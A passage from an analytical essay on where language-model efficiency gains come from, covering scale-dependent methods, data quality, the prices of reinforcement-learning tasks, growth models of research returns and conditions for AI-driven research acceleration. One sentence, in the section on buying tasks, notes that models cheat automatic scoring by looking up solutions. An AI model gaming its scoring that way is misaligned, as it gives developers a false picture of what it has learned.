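Gundlach and colleagues identify one other strongly scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, in the work known as Chinchilla, found that size and data should grow about equally. With $10^{23}$ FLOP, the 2020 rule gives a model of about 220 billion weights trained on 75 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The 2022 rule gives about 15 billion weights and 1.1 trillion tokens. By the formulas in the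 paper, the 2022 rule needs a seventh of the compute to reach the same error as the 2020 rule. At $10^{20}$ FLOP the two rules perform about equally well.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated a total by extrapolating these savings to the compute of the largest models and multiplying them. Summaries disagree about the result because the paper has changed. Most quote 6,930-fold by 2023, which comes from an earlier version. The current version reports 3,360-fold and also raises the Transformer's advantage at the smallest scale from 6.3 to 7.9. In both versions, most of the gain comes from switching from LSTMs to Transformers and rebalancing model size and data. In the earlier version, these two changes account for 89% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where two successive tenfold gains count equally.

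I put little weight on the exact total. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that the experiments used between $10^{13}$ and $10^{18}$ FLOP, and under $10^{17}$ for the LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to about $10^{23}$. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in the exponents into a very large error in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even though they held the predictions fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOP, where they had data.

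The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for LSTMs could narrow the gap or even change how it grows.

The finding that the advantage grows with compute is better supported than any estimate of the total efficiency gain, because it appears within the tested range. A few runs at $10^{20}$ FLOP would make it more convincing, and a university could afford them.

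### When more compute looks like better research

Suppose a company stops looking for new methods and trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's efficiency relative to an LSTM would still grow by about 63% a year, while it would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. An analyst who used the LSTM as the baseline would report rapid algorithmic progress even though the company had discovered nothing new.

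Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates how much the efficiency gains depend on compute scale. In the earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, the total gain between 2017 and 2025 is 21,400-fold when compute grows as it actually did. With compute fixed at $10^{18}$ FLOP, the same innovations give a 155-fold gain. Efficiency then doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the smaller gain still comes from the Transformer.

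Some measured efficiency gains may come from using existing methods in larger training runs, which makes research productivity harder to measure. If efficiency and research staff both grow tenfold, researchers seem as productive as before, but their productivity may have fallen if larger runs produced part of the gain. If companies paid for those runs because general-purpose models have many customers, the shift away from task-specific systems could have raised measured algorithmic progress without any additional discoveries.

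Larger compute budgets could also actually make researchers more productive. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods are easier to notice in large experiments. If the Transformer were still unknown in 2026, even a bad implementation would beat an LSTM by so much that somebody would probably discover it. The effects of compute and discovery would then be hard to separate, even in principle.

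The list of scale-dependent methods is probably incomplete. Forethought cites two later studies in which the compute saving from mixture-of-experts designs grows with scale. One estimates a 7-fold saving at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at $10^{20}$ FLOP, both well above the constant 2-fold saving that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. It is much less clear whether reinforcement learning for reasoning is scale-dependent. A model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes, so the method works badly on models below a certain size, but nobody has published a curve of its savings against compute. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, had too little data to test for scale-dependence, and their efficiency estimates assume there is none.

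### Where the main methods came from

In the calculation that runs to 2025, the Transformer accounts for 846-fold of the 21,400-fold efficiency gain, or about two-thirds on a logarithmic scale. Vaswani and colleagues developed it largely for translation. So if these numbers are roughly right, research on one task produced most of the measured gain in general language modelling.

Much of the gain was unavailable to translators because it appeared only with larger training runs, which weakens the argument for task-specific research. Forethought reports an extrapolated advantage of about 91-fold over the LSTM at the compute used in 2017. The rest came as developers scaled up general-purpose models, and it is hard to imagine anyone using $10^{23}$ FLOP for translation alone. Even 91-fold may be too high for translation, where the original Transformer needed about a sixth of the compute of the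 best earlier single model, though it also scored higher.

The other main methods have mixed origins:

- **Rebalancing size and data.** Hoffmann and colleagues trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text. This was general-purpose research from the start, and it accounts for nearly a quarter of the total to 2025.
- **Mixture of experts.** According to Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, the 2017 paper behind the current approach compared it with ordinary networks on both language modelling and translation.
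- **Reinforcement learning for reasoning.** OpenAI's o1 learned from mathematics and programming problems with answers that software could check. GRPO, the training method described earlier, also came out of work on mathematics.

I think researchers often found general methods while working on a narrow task with a clear score, then got most of the value by applying them broadly. But this list includes only successes, so we can't use it to estimate how often task-specific research produces something of general use.

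Much research on general-purpose models doesn't improve them either. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 20 changes to the Transformer proposed since 2021, using the same data, compute and training recipe for each. Only two gave a statistically significant improvement in a model with 1.2 billion weights, and one of those failed to train stably at 3 billion. Two of the unsuccessful changes came within 2–3% of the baseline's error in predicting text but scored 6 to 16 points lower on benchmarks, so ablations that measure only text prediction can miss large drops in performance.

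Developers rarely run such tests on their own claims. Türkoğlu examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found 73 claims of a new design or training method. Only 19 came with a controlled comparison of the model with and without the change, and 34 came with no comparison. Language models classified the claims, so the counts are approximate, and an untested method may still work. But anyone who estimates research output by counting the changes these reports present as new will probably include many that made little difference.

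### Is the progress mostly better data?

If most changes to the network save so little, better data is the obvious candidate to explain the rest of the gains. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that it explains a large fraction of them. His main example is Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 language model, which he says has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs vastly better. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's also included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, aimed at the abilities that benchmarks measure.

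Türkoğlu's code comparison supports half of this. In a widely used software library, Qwen3's attention component differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, apart from an optional feature that is off by default. The designs are therefore similar, but even two lines can matter a lot in training, and Qwen3 also had more data. Millidge says he offers no detailed evidence and relies on experience in the field.

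He did propose a good test, training old and new model designs on old and new data to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, have since run a small version of this test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public collection of text. They trained combinations of the two with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

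They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding up separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the compute savings overlap. Multiplying the separate savings of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold, while the joint improvement they measured, 1.57 times a year, compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. As with the components Gundlach and colleagues tested, there is no unique way to divide the credit.

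The result also depends on the benchmarks, because which data is better depends on the task. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had recommended. Patel and Han think this is because knowledge of law or code helps little with simple questions in English. The order could easily have been different on a programming benchmark.

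The larger objection is that filtering may matter less for big models. Mediocre text takes up capacity that a small network needs for good text, but a large network can absorb a lot of it and still learn from the good parts. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested this with plenty of compute and limited data, and concluded that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, the benefit of filtering shrinks with scale while the Transformer's grows, and an experiment at $10^{19}$ FLOP overstates how much filtering matters for the largest models. Patel and Han make a similar point about recipes, whose main contribution may have been to make very large training runs possible.

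Gundlach and colleagues can't settle the question because they didn't run experiments on data. Some readers in the forum thread attributed the unexplained part of the paper's 22,000-fold gain, a factor of about 3, to data. A coauthor replied that the paper doesn't claim this. It measures how well models predict text, whereas better data mostly improves their performance on particular tasks. I think this difference resolves much of the apparent conflict with Millidge, since the Transformer can account for most of the fall in prediction error while data accounts for most of the recent rise in benchmark scores.

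### Distillation and synthetic data

Anson Ho considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case, since both can greatly reduce the compute a model needs for its own training. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. But studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress, and Ho isn't convinced that the gains from data are large enough to explain it.

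As with DistilBERT, some of the saving is an accounting effect, because generating synthetic data also takes compute. A network uses roughly 2 operations per weight to generate a token and 6 to train on one. If a model with 100 billion weights generates a trillion tokens, that takes about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Training a model with 10 billion weights on this text takes only $6 \times 10^{22}$. An estimate that counts just the new model's training leaves out more than three-quarters of this compute, even excluding what was used to train the larger model. Less of the saving is an accounting effect if developers train many models on the same text.

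Distillation also makes it harder to tell which kind of research produced an efficiency gain. A small specialised model may get its abilities from training data written by a general-purpose model. Its efficiency then looks like the result of task-specific work, although the general-purpose model made it possible.

### Buying tasks for reinforcement learning

Developers also pay people to create data, most visibly for reinforcement learning. In January 2026, Epoch AI published an FAQ by Barber and Denain on reinforcement learning environments, based on interviews with 18 people at startups and AI companies. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks such as making a table of revenue by region.

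Specialised startups build many of these environments, as do older data companies such as Surge and Mercor, the AI companies themselves, and probably some software firms that know their own products well. The first environments were for mathematics and programming. By early 2026, demand was growing quickly for environments that cover office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records.

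These prices come from the interviews, except the one for a simple website, which Barber and Denain take from the research firm SemiAnalysis:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000 |
| A copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

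Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. Much of the work goes into preventing models from cheating the automatic scoring, for example by looking up the solution, and into getting the difficulty right, because a model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. One founder said domain knowledge and prompt-writing skill matter more for creating tasks than machine learning expertise. So some of the people improving these models are accountants or doctors who work for a supplier and don't appear in the AI companies' staff numbers.

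Training a model on a task can cost more than buying the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, with 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per task in each training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading developers not to buy cheap tasks, but the arithmetic is easy to redo with other numbers.

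Total spending is much less certain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks if none of it went on the environments themselves. OpenAI's projected compute budget for research and development in 2026 was around $19 billion, so environments were probably a small part of R&D spending. Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers of human-made data, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, and they ask the companies to publish the figures.

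### Task-specific work or broad skill?

Millidge compares this spending to the era of expert systems, except that specialists now supply examples of their reasoning instead of rules. On this view, AI companies have gone back to task-specific research and put the results inside one general-purpose model. Millidge argues that a model that needs custom training for every task still lacks the learning ability a truly general system would have.

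The opposite view is that companies buy many narrow tasks to build broad skill. One researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed said that tasks should draw on shared skills. A commenter in the forum thread adds that Claude was getting better at the video game Pokémon without having trained on it, but this is weak evidence because outsiders don't know what Claude trained on.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by researchers mostly at Apple, has better evidence, some of it for each side. They ranked web pages by similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the top-ranked pages. When they chose pages that resembled the benchmarks used for testing, their models matched a strong baseline with less than half the compute, but the models' broader abilities suffered. When they chose pages that resembled 39 other benchmarks instead, the models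 still did at least as well as the baseline on the original tests, so targeting many different tasks produced general skill. The best share of the data to train on also grew with compute, from the top 3% at $10^{20}$ FLOP to the top 30% at $10^{23}$.

This study was about choosing web text, and reinforcement learning may work differently. The transfer experiments suggest the answer depends on the model and the mixture of tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well as others, which may be one reason demand for them seemed to be shrinking.

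Even with no transfer, the task-by-task approach could achieve a lot. If a model needs 10,000 tasks for each of 1,000 occupations, at $1,000 per task, the total is $10 billion, about half of OpenAI's projected research compute budget for 2026. If it needs a million tasks per occupation, the total is $1 trillion, and transfer becomes essential. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought considers the worry that AI will need millions of worked examples for every job, which could take years or decades to collect, but doubts that this would stop progress from accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI systems could help design environments, which would make each task cheaper.

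AI companies could test which view is closer to the truth by measuring how the cost of adding a task, $a$ in the break-even model, changes as training broadens. They could train models on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of work, then count how many new tasks each model needs to reach a fixed score on a kind of work that none of them was trained on. If the number falls steeply as the training broadens, the companies are buying broad skill. If it stays about the same, they are doing task-specific research for one occupation after another.

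## Growth models: what more research effort buys and what forecasts assume

How much progress AI companies' growing budgets will bring depends partly on whether the companies are building broad skills or training AI for one occupation after another. Forecasters usually estimate the effect of more research with a growth model borrowed from economics. The model doesn't distinguish general-purpose from task-specific research, but its estimate depends heavily on which research the forecaster counts.

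### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is efficiency, $I$ is research effort, and the left side is the growth rate of efficiency. The exponent $\lambda$ determines how much faster efficiency grows when more people work at the same time. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes efficiency grow only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ determines how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones. If it is 0.5, every doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29%. The constant $\theta$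 sets how productive research is overall.

Suppose efficiency grows at a constant rate $g_A$. The left side is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, and $A^{\beta}$ has to grow as fast as $I^{\lambda}$. If effort grows at the rate $g_I$, this means that $\beta g_A = \lambda g_I$. The returns to research effort are therefore

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_I}$$

Every time efficiency doubles, research effort has to rise by a factor of $2^{1/r}$ to keep progress at the same rate. That is 41% more effort if $r$ is 2, twice as much if $r$ is 1, and four times as much if $r$ is 0.5.

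People use the division because it is easy, but it relies on steady growth. If a field stopped hiring, its efficiency would keep rising for years, though more slowly. The growth rate of effort would be zero, so the division would give infinite returns whatever the true value was.

### More productive research without higher returns

General-purpose research could be much more productive than separate research and still have the same $r$. Suppose $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1, and effort and efficiency are both tripling every year. Researchers then move to shared models, and each unit of effort becomes four times as useful because a finding now helps many tasks. In the model, this is the same as multiplying $\theta$ by four.

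Efficiency rises 9-fold in the first year after the move, 3.7-fold in the second and 3.2-fold in the third, then goes back to tripling each year. It ends up four times as high as it would have been without the move. Dividing the growth rates in the first year would give returns of 2, although the true returns were 1 throughout.

So if the shift since 2020 brought a large one-off gain, it would appear as high returns under the usual method. A forecaster who projected those returns forward would assume that the gain repeats every year.

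### Estimates for single fields

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each update improves its playing strength, and Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the computing time they save. They measured effort by the number of tests developers run each day on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so simple division gives returns of 2.4.

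But the two didn't grow steadily together, and Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency, enough to fit the full equation. The fit gave returns of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so values slightly above 1 are still compatible with the data. The simple division had given an estimate almost three times as high.

The most noticeable jump in the Stockfish record came in 2020, when the program began to use a small neural network to judge positions. Measuring research effort by tests of Stockfish leaves out the years of neural network research outside chess that made this possible. Such spillovers would make returns to research in any narrow field look better than they are, because some of the progress comes from effort that isn't counted.

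For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They started from a very vague prior, which put $r$ between 0.027 and 37.5 with 90% probability, and updated it on that average. They measured effort by counting the people who published on each subject.

| Field | What falls over time | Median $r$ | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Training compute | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
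| Reinforcement learning | Experience needed to learn a task | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Time to solve a problem | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | Time to solve a problem | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

SAT solvers look for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Linear programming finds the best plan under fixed constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. SAT solving is the only field whose interval lies entirely above 1, but the rate of progress behind that estimate is rough. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining a finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

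Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a shorter account of the same results, gives most weight to chess because chess has the best data. That makes sense statistically, but a chess engine is about as task-specific as software gets. All five estimates are for single fields, not general-purpose models. The medians for these narrow fields already range from about 0.8 to 3.5, so even a good estimate for general-purpose models would reveal little about the effect of breadth.

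It is also hard to tell whether more research effort causes productivity growth. Erdil and colleagues found that the number of researchers and overall productivity in the US rose almost in parallel from 1948 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.974. They calculate that this makes the 67 years of data only about as informative as three years for estimating $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately. At the usual significance level, they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

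Simple division is most reliable when effort and efficiency both grow smoothly, but in that case the data can't show that one caused the other. This is probably a serious problem for AI too, because AI companies' staff, compute and measured efficiency have all grown quickly over the same few years.

### Which research counts as effort

Suppose the efficiency of language models triples every year, which is roughly the 2024 estimate for text prediction. That is a growth rate of 1.10 in natural logarithms. To get the returns to research effort, we divide this by the growth rate of effort, and there are several reasonable ways to measure effort.

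One way to measure research effort is to count all papers at the five AI conferences in the keyword study, which rose from 8,733 in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025. That is a log growth rate of 0.27 a year, which gives returns of about 4. Another way is to count only the papers with a language-model keyword, which rose from fewer than 340 to 3,720 over the same period. That is a log growth rate of at least 0.80 a year, so returns are at most about 1.4, roughly a third of the first estimate.

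These numbers are only illustrative. Papers are a poor proxy for research effort, and the paper counts cover a different period from the efficiency estimate, which uses models from 2012 to 2023. Measuring effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which grows two- to threefold a year, would give returns of 1 to 1.6, but the periods still wouldn't match.

Which count is right depends on how much other AI research helps language models. Suppose that every paper without a language-model keyword is worth some fixed fraction of a paper with one:

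| Value of other papers | Log growth of effort per year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 4.0 |

This fraction is a version of the spillover fraction $s_{ij}$ from the theory section, and nobody has measured it. Neither extreme is plausible, because the broad count includes many people whose work never affects a language model, and a narrow count in 2017 would have left out the translation researchers who developed the Transformer.

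The two counts also differ when researchers change subject. If 100 researchers move from translation to language models, the narrow count rises and the broad count stays the same. We would then attribute any extra progress from the move to more effort if we used the narrow count, and to higher returns on effort if we used the broad one. The broad count can therefore make the shift to general-purpose research, which is what we want to measure, look like a property of AI research in general.

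Erdil and colleagues had to make the same choice for computer vision. They counted only authors whose papers were also about deep learning, a group that their figures imply grew by roughly 90% a year. If they had counted everyone in computer vision, and that larger group had grown by 20% a year, simple division would have given returns of about 5 instead of 1.4. They point out that narrow measures often grow much faster than broad ones when a field is new, because they start from a lower base.

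### What forecasts assume

Returns matter most to people who are trying to predict what happens if AI systems take over AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a world in which they have done so completely and the amount of hardware is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work, so compared with the last one it takes

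$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If $r$ is 0.7, the next ones take 41, 55 and 74 days, and progress fizzles out. If $r$ is 3, they take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. The dividing line is $r = 1$, where every doubling takes the same time.

Forethought puts $r$ at about 1 to 4 when computing power is growing, and at 0.5 to 2 when it is held constant. The lower range accounts for researchers having fewer chips for experiments, and for the possibility that past progress came partly from easy discoveries at each new scale of compute. In the lower range, each doubling could take between 0.7 and 2 times as long as the one before, so progress could speed up or slow down.

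To get its range of 1 to 4, Forethought starts with the single-field estimates above, giving most attention to image recognition, and a rougher calculation for algorithms in general. It then raises the result by up to a factor of two for gains, such as those from fine-tuning and running models faster, that multiply the gains from better training. It adds plausibly another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency statistics miss. These adjustments are judgment calls, and together they could matter more than the data. Forethought also mentions a preliminary analysis at Epoch AI in which returns for language models were at least as high as for image recognition. That would help, but the result would also depend on the choice of denominator.

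*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI could affect the world economy, has one variable, $S$, for the efficiency of all AI software:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \theta_S\, S^{-\phi_S}\, I_S^{\lambda_S}$$

This is the Jones model again, with total spending on software research, $I_S$, as the effort. The full version also slows progress as $S$ approaches an upper limit. In the model, a dollar spent on a network design that helps with every task has the same effect as a dollar spent on one that only helps with spreadsheets. The forecast covers the world economy, but its value of $\lambda$ for research labour, before an adjustment for spending, is loosely based on the 0.4 that Erdil and colleagues found for the chess program Stockfish.

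*GATE* also makes a strong assumption about breadth. It ranks all tasks in the economy by difficulty and assumes AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. For example, suppose AI can do 10% of tasks today and would need a million times as much effective compute to do all of them. Once automation is under way, each tenfold increase adds another 15% of tasks. The model doesn't require anyone to collect examples or build a reinforcement learning environment for a particular job, so it leaves out the adaptation cost $a$ from the break-even model. The paper acknowledges that leaving out data could make automation look too fast, and that a single efficiency variable can't distinguish methods that do existing tasks with less compute from methods that make new tasks possible.

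Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also use a single measure of algorithmic progress in their forecast of time horizons, the source of the 3.5-fold efficiency estimate in an earlier section. But they assume that this progress comes from growing investment in compute. In their figures, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve about threefold, with the time horizon doubling every seven months. If compute growth slowed to 2.1-fold a year, it would be half as fast on a logarithmic scale. The horizon would then double every 10 months if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, or every 14 months if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute.

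None of these models could be used to ask what happens if a company moves part of its research budget from general methods to particular tasks. A version that could might replace the single equation with one for each task:

$$\frac{1}{A_i}\frac{dA_i}{dt} = \theta_i\, A_i^{-\beta_i}\,(e_i + s_i G)^{\lambda_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the effort spent only on task $i$, $G$ is the effort spent on general-purpose methods, and $s_i$ is the fraction of that general effort useful for task $i$. Estimating the equations would require separate records of efficiency and effort for every task. AI companies may have such records of their own spending, but no outsider does.

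### When AI speeds up its own development

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) extend the Jones model to the present situation, in which AI systems do part of the research and people still do the rest. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if staff, chips and data stopped growing, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

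Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The term $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how effective research effort responds to capabilities. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort leads to better algorithms. The product of the three terms measures the strength of this loop.

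They define capability as $e^{\text{ECI}}$. With their estimate of 6.5 for $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the ECI by 0.065 points. They take $r$ to be 1, because efficiency, staff and compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to add another 1% of research effort, so a full point has to add about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

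Cunningham and colleagues think the real figure has been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that comes to

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9% per point. To reach 15% per point, the productivity gain would have to be more than ninefold.

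The 9% is probably too high for the whole period. Engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineering doesn't speed up experiments that are waiting for chips. The fourfold figure also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. If the true gain were twofold, each point would have been worth only about 4%.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have raised productivity by 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the value of a point to be rising, and don't rule out that the loop will become self-sustaining soon.

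The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It depends on $r$, and therefore on which research counts as effort:

| Source of $r$ | Returns | Required productivity gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 19% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | 15% |
| Language-model papers | 1.4 | 11% |
| All conference papers | 4 | 4% |

With the broadest count, 9% would be more than enough for an acceleration. Conference papers are a poor measure of effort, and Cunningham and colleagues' inputs are closer to the work on leading models, so this result isn't a good reason to think an acceleration has begun. But it does mean we shouldn't rely much on the comparison of 9% with 15%. The threshold could also be higher, because companies have recently begun to use far more compute for coding agents. If effort is now growing faster than threefold a year and efficiency isn't, $r$ is below 1, which raises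 the threshold.

The estimate of 6.5 may also be too high, because it comes from a comparison across many models and so probably includes some of the effect of better algorithms. Ho and colleagues' estimate from the Llama families is equivalent to an $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ of about 4, which would raise the threshold from 15% to 25%. The calculation also assumes that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale of compute, but the ablation studies suggest they are not.

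### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop needs AI to get better at AI research, but it doesn't need AI to get better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split capability in two. Narrow capability, $C_1$, is the ability to improve algorithms, and broad capability, $C_2$, is the ability to do other economically valuable work. Only $C_1$ feeds back into research. The condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate is

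$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} > 1$$

where $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which researchers add to efficiency. The first term is the direct effect of existing efficiency on further progress, $1 - \beta$ in the Jones model, and the second is the loop through AI's research ability. Broad capability doesn't appear in the condition, so AI could get better and better at improving algorithms while its progress at other work slowed down.

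For broad capability to accelerate as well, the sum has to exceed 1 after adding a third term:

$$\frac{d \log \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d \log A}$$

The third term measures whether efficiency gains become more or less useful for other work as they accumulate. Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2, so the growth rate of efficiency rises by 15% each time efficiency doubles. If the third term is −0.3, a given efficiency gain adds 19% less to broad capability with each doubling. The growth rate of broad capability then falls by about 7% per doubling, even though efficiency is growing faster and faster.

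One reason the third term could be negative is that some tasks require data that better algorithms don't supply. Better algorithms may be enough for AI to surpass people at optimising code, where a computer can measure the result and the model can try again. But a model learning to manage a construction project needs examples or feedback that are slow and expensive to get. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They expect this to happen in mathematics and software too, because answers there are also easy to check.

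Even within AI research, progress on one part may not spread to others. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that each take half the compute, and AI agents can improve only one of them. If they make that part 100 times cheaper, the total compute falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency nearly doubles. Some parts also have limited room to improve. If the code that runs on a chip already achieves half of the chip's maximum speed, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever it is good at, and further gains then depend on progress on the rest.

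NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train fastest, offers a little evidence of such limits. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The curve for the agents comes from a single run, and newer models may do better.

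Research on a narrow task could still produce broadly useful methods, as work on translation did with the Transformer. While trying to raise a benchmark score, an AI system might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use them. Either would reduce the need for data on each new kind of work.

Broad capability also helps fund research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower economic loop, in which more capable AI earns more money and the company spends it on chips and data, which make AI more capable. This loop depends on AI doing work that customers will pay for. A company whose models became much better at improving algorithms, but little better at accounting or customer service, might therefore find it harder to pay for the next round of research. Investors could cover the difference for a while, and they already finance much of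 what AI companies spend.
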